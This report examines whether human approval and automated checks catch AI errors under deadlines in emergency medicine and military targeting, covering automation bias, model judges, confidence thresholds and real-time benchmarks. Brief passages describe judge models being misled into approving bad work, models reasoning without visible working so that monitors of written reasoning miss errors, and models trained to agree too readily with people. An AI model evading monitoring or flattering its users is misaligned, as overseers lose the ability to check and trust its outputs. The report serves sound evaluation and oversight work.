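Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions in their mammogram experiment correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. In real use, a good model builds similar credibility over weeks. If it is wrong 2% of the time, someone who checks 50 outputs in a shift will find one error on average. It is natural to check less after finding so few errors, and the theory of checking predicts that people who overestimate a model's reliability let more errors through.

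Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Someone who mostly approves a model's outputs can lose it, and then has to rebuild it before judging an unusual recommendation. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout could afterwards summarise about two of the seven documents, compared with three for those without it. The chatbot group also judged the trustworthiness of 34% of sources correctly, compared with 44% for the group without it.

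Checkers who must first catch up on the situation have less time to find errors. A checker who takes two minutes on average to find an error catches 39% of errors in one minute, but only 22% if they spend the first half-minute working out what is happening. Richard and colleagues expect this problem to grow with AI agents in military command, because agents that adapt and pass work to one another make the system harder for operators to understand and leave them less time to intervene.

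At the speeds in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, a person under time pressure could handle about 65 cases an hour by answering before reading the advice, or 88 by reading the advice first. If 80 cases arrive every hour, a supervisor can keep up only by reading the advice first, the method with more overreliance.

### Remedies and what they cost in time

The most obvious remedy for anchoring is to ask people to answer before they see the advice. In the alien puzzles, this reduced overreliance but added about a third to the time per case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether 70 US doctors did better answering before or after they saw an analysis from a system based on GPT-4. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85% and took 631 seconds per case, while those who answered first scored 82% and took 688 seconds.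 Neither difference was statistically significant. But the doctors who saw the analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors in the analysis, so the trial cannot show whether answering first protects doctors from bad advice.

Committing to an answer before seeing the model's gives incomplete protection at best against its mistakes. All the doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues did this, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model disagreed and was wrong. People in a hurry can also rely on a model too little. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time to reconsider a first answer usually made them rely on the AI less, which is harmful when the AI is right.

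The model should not see the person's answer before giving its own. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of cases and found that the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases where the model went first and 48% of cases where it had the doctor's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model may present a doctor's own view as if it were independent analysis. The doctor may then mistake it for a second opinion.

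It may be enough to require people to answer before seeing advice only where doing so helps most. Among the alien doctors who got a mix of advice types under time pressure, those prone to overreliance scored 55% on hard puzzles when advice came first and 70% when it came after their own initial answer. The others did about as well either way and were faster with advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups. To use the method, a hospital or a command post would need to know in advance who overrelies and which cases are hard.

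Showing sources can shorten a check if the reader compares them with the answer. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors to judge whether each citation supported the model's answer. When doctors were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they found at least one citation supportive and 34% of the time if they found none. When doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they found no supportive citation, but in only 8 of 23 where they found at least one. The numbers are small, and the study didn't assign apparent support at random, so questions with misleading citations may have been harder. Reading a source also takes time, and readers who only glance at a citation may become more confident in an answer they haven't checked.

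Other kinds of explanation have the same weakness. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. An explanation is most useful when it points to something the reader can quickly test, such as a blood result or a radar track.

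**Displaying uncertainty** has better evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the whole display together, so it cannot show which part helped.

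A coloured light takes only a moment to read. The three extra models need time to produce it, though they can work while the doctor reads the case. A greater worry is that other models may detect errors planted by a researcher more easily than errors they would make themselves. If all the models make the same error, the light will be green next to a wrong answer, and the doctor may check that answer even less than before.

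**Inserting known errors** among the model's outputs directly measures reviewers' vigilance. If one output in 20 is a planted error and each review takes a minute, the tests use three minutes of every hour. That matters little in an office, but in a busy emergency department it takes time away from patients. If a reviewer approves a planted error, software must also withdraw it before anyone can act on it. The errors should look like the model's real ones and be rare enough that reviewers do not start to expect them.

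### When human approval counts as a safeguard

Human approval reduces errors only if people reject wrong outputs more often than right ones. The overall approval rate does not measure this. Suppose a model is wrong in 5 of 100 outputs and an officer approves 97. The officer may have stopped three of the five errors, or may have rejected three correct outputs and let all five errors through.

The essential measurement is therefore the rejection rate on outputs known to be wrong. If a model errs in a share q of cases and reviewers reject a share d of its errors, then the share of outputs that are escaped errors is

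q × (1 − d)

If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers who reject 80% of its errors let through wrong answers in 2% of all cases, and reviewers who reject 30% let them through in 7%. A test of reviewers has to include cases where they would not have known the answer alone. Chanda and colleagues' model was wrong in 92 decisions. In 44 of these, the doctor had also started with a wrong answer, and none of those 44 ended up right.

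Testers also need to measure how often reviewers reject correct outputs. A reviewer who rejects 5% of 900 correct recommendations sends back 45, and under a short deadline some of those decisions will come too late. Comparing this rate with the rejection rate for incorrect outputs shows whether reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones or are just rejecting more of everything.

Both rates apply only to the test conditions, so the test should give reviewers the real decision window, the usual number of outputs per hour and the other duties that normally compete for their attention. The error rate should also be realistic. Half of the recommendations contained errors in Qazi and colleagues' trial, as did half of those given to the misled doctors in the earlier trial, and people who keep finding mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Some people over-rely on advice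 more than others, and do so fairly consistently, so a team's average can hide one member who approves almost everything.

Reviewers' confidence can't replace these figures. The pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study felt more confident with the model than without it, and they gave its advice more weight when they felt most confident.

Testers should also compare the results with what the person and the model each achieve alone in the same time. If the model alone makes fewer serious errors than the pair, the approval step is causing harm. If the person alone does better than the pair, there is no reason to show the advice. Testers should record whether each rejection left time for a better decision.

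## Which checks can software make within seconds?

Software should catch the mistakes it can find in a millisecond, so that a reviewer who has one minute for an output can look for others. Automated checks range from simple arithmetic to battle simulations. The slower checks are worth using only for errors that the faster ones miss.

### Fixed rules

A rule check compares an output with limits that people set in advance. For a proposed strike, software can look up the weapon's range and reject the proposal if the target is beyond it. For a prescription, it can multiply the dose per kilogram by the patient's weight and compare the result with the permitted maximum. The comparison takes far less than a millisecond, so most of the delay comes from fetching the records.

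Rules can also limit what an agent does. Richard and colleagues describe special languages in which testers specify, for example, which kinds of action need prior authorisation. A checker applies these rules when the model's text becomes a command to another program, and blocks forbidden commands before they run. Such rules catch some errors that more sophisticated checks miss. *BabelJudge* (2026), a paper on using language models to judge other models' work, warns that these judges can miss calls to tools that do not exist and wrong values given to real tools. A program with a list of the available tools and their permitted values will catch every nonexistent tool and every value outside the limits.

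A rule cannot catch an error that stays within its limits, such as a normal dose of the wrong drug or a strike on the wrong building within range. It can also fail when its data are wrong. If someone enters an 80 kg patient's weight in pounds, as 176, a weight-based dose rule will allow more than twice the proper maximum. Some correct outputs also break the rules, as when a specialist deliberately exceeds the usual dose, so someone must have the authority and time to override a rejection. Richard and colleagues add that a commander's goal in ordinary language is too vague to prove anything about. Rules therefore work better for enforcing outer limits, such as no-strike areas, than for checking whether a plan achieves its purpose.

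### Comparison with source documents

Software can check facts by splitting an answer into separate claims, retrieving passages from a trusted document and having a model decide whether they support each claim. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested this method on European heart-disease guidelines. The first answers contained 284 confirmed hallucinations. After detection and correction, 32 final answers, or 1.7% of the total, still contained a genuine error. A second model judge confirmed 82.4% of the hallucinations the system caught, which suggests that about one in six was a false alarm. Most of the rejected claims had changed a threshold or the scope of a recommendation, and the verifier judged each claim from only five short passages. The paper concludes that further progress depends on more reliable verification rather than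 better first answers.

A claim can match the text and still be wrong. If a medical note records that a patient's father had rectal bleeding, a model may quote the note accurately but attribute the symptom to the patient. *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts signs of bowel cancer from such notes, therefore checks separately who had the symptom, when they had it and whether the note records it as present. Before it accepts that a symptom is absent, it searches the note for evidence to the contrary. Neither step helps if the source is wrong or out of date, as when a model accurately quotes yesterday's report of a launcher's position and an aircraft is sent there after the launcher has moved.

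How long a check takes depends on the length of the source. According to *Fast and Faithful* (2026), clinical trial reports are often 20,000 to 50,000 tokens long, and regulatory filings can exceed 100,000. Small verification models are fast but usually cannot read that much at once, so they leave part of the document unchecked. Large models can read all of it but take too long for interactive use. *Fast and Faithful* proposes a small model trained to process whole documents. Linking each claim to its source passage saves time for human checkers and also reduces how much text software has to read.

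### Agreement among repeated answers

Software can also put the same question to a model several times and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a person's birthday three times and got three different dates, so at least two were wrong. Five simultaneous requests take about as long as the slowest one, but use five times the computing power of a single request. Software can compare map references immediately, but it needs another model to decide whether two paragraphs of advice mean the same thing.

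How much a majority vote helps depends on why the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 20% of the time. If each attempt goes wrong independently, a majority vote of five attempts is wrong only 5.8% of the time. But suppose half of these errors come from a falsehood the model has learned, which makes it wrong every time on 10% of the questions, and the rest are random. The vote is then wrong 11% of the time. In about nine out of ten of those cases all five answers agree, so a reviewer who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would approve the wrong answer.

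Asking different models does not fully solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models share an error and apply it consistently, a check has no contradiction to find. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, though disagreement is still a good reason to look closer.

### A second model as judge

A model judge is a language model that checks an output against a written standard, called a rubric, and returns a verdict. It can assess matters that no rule covers, such as whether a plan deals with the problem the commander described. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports how long three language models took to make 5,003 judgements. The fastest took 859 seconds and the slowest 6,298. The models handled 16 to 32 requests at once on most of the test sets, so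 a single verdict took very roughly 3 to 6 seconds from the fastest and 20 to 40 from the slowest. A "decision model", which writes no text and returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers, finished the whole set in 29 seconds.

**A model judge can change its verdict when it repeats the same comparison.** Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 requests, then ran the same comparison again at temperature zero. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the requests, but the average score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The unstable verdicts were mainly close calls. Where the judge had found the two answers equal, 43% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% where it had strongly preferred one. New instructions that put accuracy first altered 26.9% of outcomes and again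 hardly moved the average. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from approving one, so these rates may not carry over. But a judge with a good average score can still be unreliable on the one output that an officer has to act on.

Richard and colleagues report that verdicts also shift when someone rewords a rubric without changing its meaning. Verdicts can also stay the same when the meaning changes, which may be worse. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the standards for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A small model wrote the reversed standards, and although the researchers checked them by hand, flawed reversals may explain some of the failures. If the rest are genuine, the judge often based its verdicts on something other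 than the standard it was given. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that stronger judges are less sensitive to wording and that a majority vote among judges helps, though each extra vote helps less.

**Two models can share an error.** Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the cases where a decision model was most confident and disagreed with the human raters. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these cases may reflect odd human ratings rather than model errors. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern, with more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Choosing a judge from another company should help, but it may help less as models improve.

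A judge model catches fewer errors if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and the judge would make the same mistake in half of them. If the judge misses those shared errors and catches 80% of the rest, 6% of outputs are undetected errors, compared with 2% if it caught 80% of all errors. Testers therefore have to measure a judge's detection rate on errors that this particular model made, not on planted ones.

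People who can influence what a judge reads can also mislead it into approving bad work.

Richard and colleagues cite better results from judges that gather their own evidence before giving a verdict and come close to human reliability on software tasks. Overall, they still advise using judges to explore results and decide what needs attention, not to certify that a system is safe.

Some judges also read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this written reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several properties that oversight relies on and that are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than expected.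 One of these properties is that models need to write their reasoning down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without visible working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A judge that finds nothing wrong in the written reasoning may therefore have missed an error in a step that the model didn't write down.

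### Simulating a plan

A plan that satisfies every rule and matches every source can still fail when an opponent reacts. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes plans for air attacks and tests them in a simulated battle. Three AI agents propose routes, estimate their risks and combine them into timed actions for bombers and fighters. A rule check returns any violations to the planner for repair. The simulator then runs the plan exactly as written against an opponent. The opponent uses a language model, trained on earlier simulated battles, to predict where the aircraft will go and position its defences accordingly.

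Against this opponent, IFPV's plans destroyed the target 61% of the time. When single models wrote plans without the other agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each succeeded 49% of the time, GLM-5 13% and Qwen3-Max-Thinking 3%. The paper's headline gains come from a separate test against a simpler, rule-based opponent. In that test, the full system succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 72% for a single model writing the plan in one step, a relative gain of 19.4%. The average number of aircraft lost fell 41.7%, from 2.28 to 1.33.

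The same plans did much better or worse depending on who opposed them.

| Plans written by | Scenario | Success against rule-based opponent | Against GLM-5 | Against IFPV's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | easy | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | difficult | 55% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | easy | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | difficult | 65% | 100% | 53% |

A tester who used only GLM-5 as the opponent would have concluded that two of these sets of plans never fail. DeepSeek-V3's plans also did better in the "difficult" scenario than in the "easy" one against all three opponents, so the scenario labels are a poor guide to how demanding a test is.

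A more sophisticated opponent can accidentally make a test easier. When the researchers trained the opponent's model in the ordinary way, one plan's success rate rose from 62% to 90%, possibly because decoys had drawn the defences away from the bombers. When they changed the training to give more weight to the bombers, the same plan's success rate fell to 53%. A tester who had only the opponent trained in the ordinary way could not have known that the 90% came from a fault in the test.

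The simulation is two-dimensional, and the opponent does not try to detect deception. The attackers never adapt, which keeps the test focused on the plan but is unlike a real operation. Success therefore shows only that a plan survived this opponent in this world, but a defeat can reveal weaknesses that a reviewer would miss when reading the plan. In a comparison of seven plans, a language model ranked one fourth based on its text, but the simulation ranked it sixth because it involved flying into the path of predicted fire.

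Huang, Hu and colleagues do not report how long a check takes. Their settings allow 100 runs of up to 200 steps each, or 20,000 in all. If the opponent's model needed a tenth of a second per step, the test would take up to 33 minutes on one machine, or up to 20 seconds if the runs were done in parallel. The test could fit into deliberate planning but would often be too slow for a fleeting target.

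### Sending uncertain outputs to a person

Escalation to a human is a rule that sends uncertain or high-stakes outputs to a person and lets the rest pass. The usual method needs a confidence figure for each output. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, get one by asking a model whether an answer is correct and comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no":

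confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a language model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the confidence in "yes" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The confidence figures are then corrected for any tendency to be too high or too low, using 100 questions with known answers.

In this example, a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. It assigns 99% confidence to 500 of them, 95% to 200, 80% to 200 and 55% to 100. If it is well calibrated, these groups contain 5, 10, 40 and 45 errors. Reviewers spend 3.2 minutes on each output they receive and catch 80% of the errors, as in the earlier example where finding an error takes two minutes on average. The last column of the table shows the results if the groups instead contain 30, 20, 25 and 25 errors.

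| Confidence below which a person reviews | Outputs reviewed | Review time | Errors passed without review | Errors reviewers miss | Escaped errors | Escaped errors with poor calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no review | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 100 | 5.3 hours | 55 | 9 | 64 | 80 |
| 90% | 300 | 16 hours | 15 | 17 | 32 | 60 |
| 97% | 500 | 26.7 hours | 5 | 19 | 24 | 44 |
| review everything | 1,000 | 53.3 hours | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

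The first 100 reviews prevent 36 escaped errors and take about 9 minutes per error prevented. Raising the threshold from 90% to 97% adds 80 minutes of review for each further error prevented, and reviewing everything after that adds 400 minutes for each.

Where to set the threshold depends on what a review costs and what it prevents. If c is the harm from a wrong action, d the share of errors that reviewers catch and r the cost of one review, a review is worthwhile when the confidence is below

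1 − r/(d·c)

For a harm of 1,000 units, if delay does 10 units of damage a minute, a 3.2-minute review does 32 units of damage and the threshold is 96%. If delay does 25 units of damage a minute, the threshold falls to 90%.

The formula holds only if there are enough reviewers. If the team has only 16 hours in total, raising the threshold from 90% to 97% cuts the review time per output from 3.2 minutes to 1.9. Reviewers then miss 38% of the errors in the outputs they review, so the stricter threshold increases escaped errors from 32 to 41.

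Poor calibration lets more errors through. In the last column of the table, the model is still right 90% of the time and its average confidence is still 90%, so neither figure shows a problem. But at a threshold of 90%, 60 errors get through instead of 32, for the same 16 hours of work. Correcting the confidence labels would change "99%" to 94%, but it would not separate the 30 wrong outputs in that group from the 470 right ones. To discover the problem once the model is in use, someone has to review a random sample of the outputs that pass the threshold.

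### Adding a larger model before the person

In a cascade, a small model answers first, a larger one takes over if the first answer looks doubtful, and a person handles the cases that remain uncertain. Fanconi and van der Schaar tested this with two small open models, Llama-1B and Llama-8B, on two sets of school science questions and two of medical examination questions. They measured the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, relative to using the larger model for everything.

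When the larger model checked the smaller one's answers, the cascade did 118% better on the easier science set and 38% better on the harder one. On the medical sets, MedQA and MedMCQA, the same check changed performance by +5.6% and −3.7%, with standard errors of more than 9 points, so neither showed a reliable benefit. Having the smaller model check its own answers gave no reliable gain on any set. Five repeated checks did not consistently beat one. With the method that did best on the science questions, repeating the check five times reduced the gain on the easier set from 118% to 98%.

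The researchers also simulated a cascade that adjusted its thresholds whenever a person supplied the right answer. Over 1,000 questions, with penalties for errors, computing and requests for help, it did better than either model alone on three of the four sets. The result on MedQA was again unclear, and the paper suggests poor confidence estimates as the likely reason. The researchers assumed that the person was always right.

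These models are tiny by current standards, but Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar limit with models from 2026. Their cascades, which began with a fast decision model, saved money but were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. A second model adds accuracy only when it is right and the first is wrong, which happens in few cases because the models share errors. In an emergency, a cascade therefore mainly saves time on easy cases, and difficult ones still need a person or better information.

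### Which checks should block an output

A check should block an output automatically only if it rarely rejects correct outputs and someone can confirm the fault it flags at a glance. Fixed rules meet this standard when their data are reliable. The simplest source comparisons also meet it, such as checking that a cited report exists and contains the quotation attributed to it. A simulation can block a physically impossible plan, such as one in which an aircraft would run out of fuel on the way.

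The other checks should rank outputs for human review. If the cardiology system blocked every claim it considered false, about one blocked claim in six would be correct. Disagreement among repeated answers, a judge's objection and a defeat in simulation are good reasons to put an output at the top of a reviewer's queue, with the doubtful part marked. Software should not discard an output unread because of these signs, or approve one because they are absent.

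Blocking an output also takes time, because someone still needs an answer. In the earlier example, the window is 60 seconds, each attempt has 10 seconds of latency and carrying out the order takes 20. The model can make a first attempt and at most three repairs, which would leave no time for a person to review the result. It is better to ask for several options at the start, run the rules on all of them and give the reviewer those that pass.

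## What must a test reproduce to predict performance at operational speed?

To predict performance in an emergency, a test has to let the situation keep changing while the model works out its answer. Most benchmarks for language models instead pause the situation until the model responds. A model that answers in two seconds and one that needs two minutes therefore face the same situation, and the score reflects only the quality of their decisions.

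*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,120 tasks in a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model thinks. In one task, the model has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best overall score but completed none of the time-sensitive tasks.

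| GPT-5's reasoning setting | All tasks | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| minimal | 18.2% | 5.2% |
| low | 34.6% | 2.3% |
| high | 42.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-5's score on the time-sensitive tasks at the high setting rose from 0% to 34.4% when the researchers stopped counting the time it spent generating text. Much of the failure was therefore due to late answers rather than bad decisions. The models tested date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but any model that gains accuracy by thinking longer can also answer too late.

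### How a real-time test works

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents three games built around the same loop. The program shows the model the current state and starts a timer. If the model answers before the timer runs out, the program carries out the answer. Otherwise, it applies a default action, which is to keep moving in the same direction in two of the games and to stand still in the third. The game moves on whether or not the model has answered, so a late plan may no longer fit the situation. In one example, a snake crashes into a wall because it moved forward while the model was planning its route.

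When a model's output is late, the test should apply the same default outcome as the real task. For example, a nurse may decide without the triage model if it is late, and a launcher may escape if a strike option arrives late.

Test designers also have to choose how to measure time. Running everything on a real clock is the most realistic method, but the results vary with the computer and its workload. *ARE* (2025), a paper on the platform behind Gaia2, describes a compromise: the software pauses the simulated world during each request to the model, then moves the world's clock forward by the time the request took. Wen and colleagues count tokens instead, and their games advance one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens the model writes. This makes results repeatable on any hardware. On the service they used, 8,000 tokens took about six minutes.

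*CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated workplace, advances its clock with each action the agent takes instead of measuring real time, which would make scores depend on server speed. Leaving out server speed makes sense when comparing models in general. But a hospital or a command post uses the model and the servers together, so its tests should include the delays of both.

### How much a late answer costs

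*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off between speed and quality in share trading and in the video game Street Fighter. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They varied how many bits the computer used for each number in its calculations, because using fewer bits makes a model faster but less accurate.

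In the trading test, each model started with $10,000 and received second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from one day in August 2024. When a profitable gap between buying and selling prices appeared, the simulated exchange gave better prices to models that answered sooner.

| Model | Latency | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 16 bits | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 14 billion, 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.1% |
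| 14 billion, 8 bits with a fifth of layers at 4 | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 14 billion, 8 bits with two fifths of layers at 4 | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 7 billion, 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion, 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.9% |

Speeding up the large model helped until its decisions got worse, but speeding up the smaller model only increased its losses because it was already making bad trades.

In Street Fighter, a 3-billion-parameter model with a latency of about 200 milliseconds did best, beating its own slower 16-bit version in 80% of 40 matches. Compressing it a little further reduced its latency to 178 milliseconds but cut its win rate to 12.5%. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds brings no benefit. The researchers used the same tests to choose each model's best setting and to report its results, and the trading results cover a single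 day, so the exact best settings may not hold elsewhere.

These scores combine the effects of speed and quality. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, found a way to separate them. They trained a small neural network, not a language model, to imitate a scripted player in the shooting game Doom. Then they ran three players through the same games on a real clock:

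- the script, with no added delay
- the same script, which before each action sent a request to the network's server, waited for the answer and threw it away
- the network itself

The script hit with 95.5% of its shots, the delayed script with 86.8% and the network with 80.0%. The two losses are therefore

loss from delay = 95.5 − 86.8 = 8.7 points

loss from worse decisions = 86.8 − 80.0 = 6.8 points

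A faster network could recover only the first loss, and better training could recover only the second. When the researchers retrained the network on situations from its own games, its accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.1 points in different runs on the same computer.

On a second computer, the loss from delay disappeared, while the loss from worse decisions was 5.6 points. The network usually needed only about 2 milliseconds per decision, and each frame of the game lasted 28.6 milliseconds. But timing on the first computer was irregular, and the game often moved on before the player had read the new frame. Pausing the game and rounding each delay to whole frames, a common shortcut, hid almost all of this effect. The shortcut gave an accuracy of 98.6% for the network, compared with 83.8% in real-time play on the same games. A laboratory test on different hardware could mislead a buyer in the same way.

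*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader study, testing 30 models on 92,125 questions from 268 public sources and 138 simulated environments ranging from web shopping to driving. On the questions that did not involve agents, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, at 81.1%, and typically took 2.3 seconds. Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, a decision model that writes no text, scored 73.0% in 0.23 seconds.

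Accuracy on single steps poorly predicted success on complete tasks. Three models each chose correctly in 67.8% of recorded steps, but they succeeded in 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of complete tasks. One likely reason is that errors carry forward in a complete task, while a recorded step starts from the same point whatever the model chose earlier.

The benchmark has a real-time mode, in which the world advances by the model's median latency while the model's previous action continues. However, only 14 of the 138 environments use it, and only 9 of those count towards the success rates above, which average 127 environments. The rates therefore mostly measure performance in environments that pause until the model responds. Chen and colleagues also did not run Claude Opus 5.5 in the environments, so the results do not show how much of its eight-point lead would remain with a two-second delay.

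### Quality as a curve over deadlines

Accuracy alone cannot show which model is better, because the ranking can change with the deadline. Suppose a careful model is right 95% of the time and has a median latency of 20 seconds, while a fast model is right 85% of the time and usually answers within 5 seconds. If a late answer counts as a failure, each model's score is its accuracy multiplied by the share of answers that arrive in time.

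| Deadline | Careful model: answers in time | Careful model: right and in time | Fast model: answers in time | Fast model: right and in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0% | 0% | 80% | 68% |
| 10 s | 10% | 10% | 96% | 82% |
| 20 s | 50% | 48% | 99% | 84% |
| 30 s | 75% | 71% | 100% | 85% |
| 60 s | 95% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| 120 s | 100% | 95% | 100% | 85% |

With a 30-second deadline, the more accurate model scores 14 points lower than the fast model, even though its median latency is well within the limit. To overtake the fast model, it has to answer in time in more than 89% of cases (85/95), so the relevant figure is the latency of its slowest tenth of answers.

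The deadline in this table is only the model's share of the decision window. In the earlier case of a 60-second window, the order and a 30-second review leave the model 10 seconds. With that deadline, the careful model gives a correct answer in time in about one case in ten.

Lateness is not always a complete failure. If F is the share of answers that arrive in time, a is their accuracy and b is how often the default turns out to be right, then

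score = F × a + (1 − F) × b

With a 30-second deadline, the careful model does better if the default, meaning what happens when the model is late, is right more than 55% of the time. An experienced nurse who then decides alone might well be right more often than that, but if a missile launcher drives away before the model answers, the opportunity to act is lost.

The formula needs the accuracy of the answers that arrive in time, which may differ from the model's overall accuracy. Hard cases often take longer, so the answers that meet a short deadline may be mostly for the easy ones. Testers should therefore run the model against each deadline and count every case, including those it doesn't answer in time, because leaving them out makes a slow model look better than it is.

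Wen and colleagues measured points on such a curve. A model with no limit on its planning time scored 0.92 out of 1 under the lightest time pressure and 0.05 under the heaviest. Time pressure did not affect a faster model that always answered in time, but that model's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. A combination of the two, in which the fast model could read the slow model's unfinished reasoning, fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure. The best design can therefore differ between easy and hard cases, so testers should draw a separate curve for each.

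**Slow answers matter more than typical ones near a deadline.** Shin and colleagues also simulated a conveyor belt on which each part reaches a gate 400 milliseconds after a camera sees it. If no decision has arrived by then, the part passes even if it is defective. Delaying a perfect script's decisions by up to 380 milliseconds did not hurt its performance. At delays of 400 milliseconds or more, every decision was late, and the script did exactly as badly as the less accurate network.

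With an added delay of 340 to 370 milliseconds, the network's median response time of 3.7 milliseconds should have left time to spare before the deadline. But 6% to 13% of decisions were late because the researchers were running four simulations at once, and the slowest 1% of responses took at least 66.7 milliseconds. When they ran one simulation at a time, an average of less than 0.5% of decisions were late. A test that applied the median delay to every decision, as System1-Arena's real-time mode does, would not have revealed the problem.

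A latency report should give the median response time and the times within which 95% and 99% of answers arrive, measured with as many simultaneous users as the system will have in service. Slow responses matter even more for agents, which make many calls per task. If one call in 100 is slow and slow calls are independent, 18% of tasks with 20 calls will include at least one slow call. But slow calls often occur together when a server is busy, so testers should time the whole task.

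### What games and simulators leave out

Games let researchers replay the same situation thousands of times, change only the delay and score every outcome exactly. They are therefore good for testing whether a system can handle a situation that changes while it decides, and whether speed or judgement limits its performance. The results above are strong evidence that paused tests can rank models in the wrong order.

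Tests on games do not show how fast a model has to be in a command post or an emergency department. Even two scenes of the same game can call for different speeds. In one of Shin and colleagues' Doom scenes, holding each action for two frames cut the network's hit accuracy by 59 points. In another, holding each action for four frames raised its average score by 46 points. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the best model for trading had 14 billion parameters and the best for fighting had 3 billion. If the best balance between speed and quality changes this much between games, we can't assume it carries over to triage.

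The time scales also differ, since a delay of a fifth of a second hurts performance in a fighting game, while a staff officer often has minutes. Games have an agreed score, but people may never agree on how to score a choice between two courses of action, even afterwards. Most importantly, the models in these tests acted alone, while nurses and officers have to read, question and approve what a model proposes. System1-Arena does include 167 emergency visits with expert-reviewed triage levels, but these are static questions, so no new patients arrive while the model answers.

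A simulator for triage or targeting should take its events and timing from records of real work. Testers could replay an emergency department's arrivals from a busy night, releasing each test result when it originally came in. This would show whether the advice came in time and whether experts agreed with it, but not how patients would have fared under different decisions.

### Other conditions to vary

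Conditions other than the deadline also change between a laboratory and an operation. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) lists factors that military testers can vary. It is a survey with practical suggestions, not an experiment, so it does not establish which factors matter most.

Tests can start by reproducing missing and contradictory information. O'Brien suggests adding documents that are obsolete, wrong or in conflict with others, and asking questions that no document answers. The right response to these questions is "I don't know". Testers should also ask questions that contain a false assumption, because training can make models too ready to agree with people. If an officer asks which of two bridges to strike and the latest report shows only one still standing, the model should point this out.

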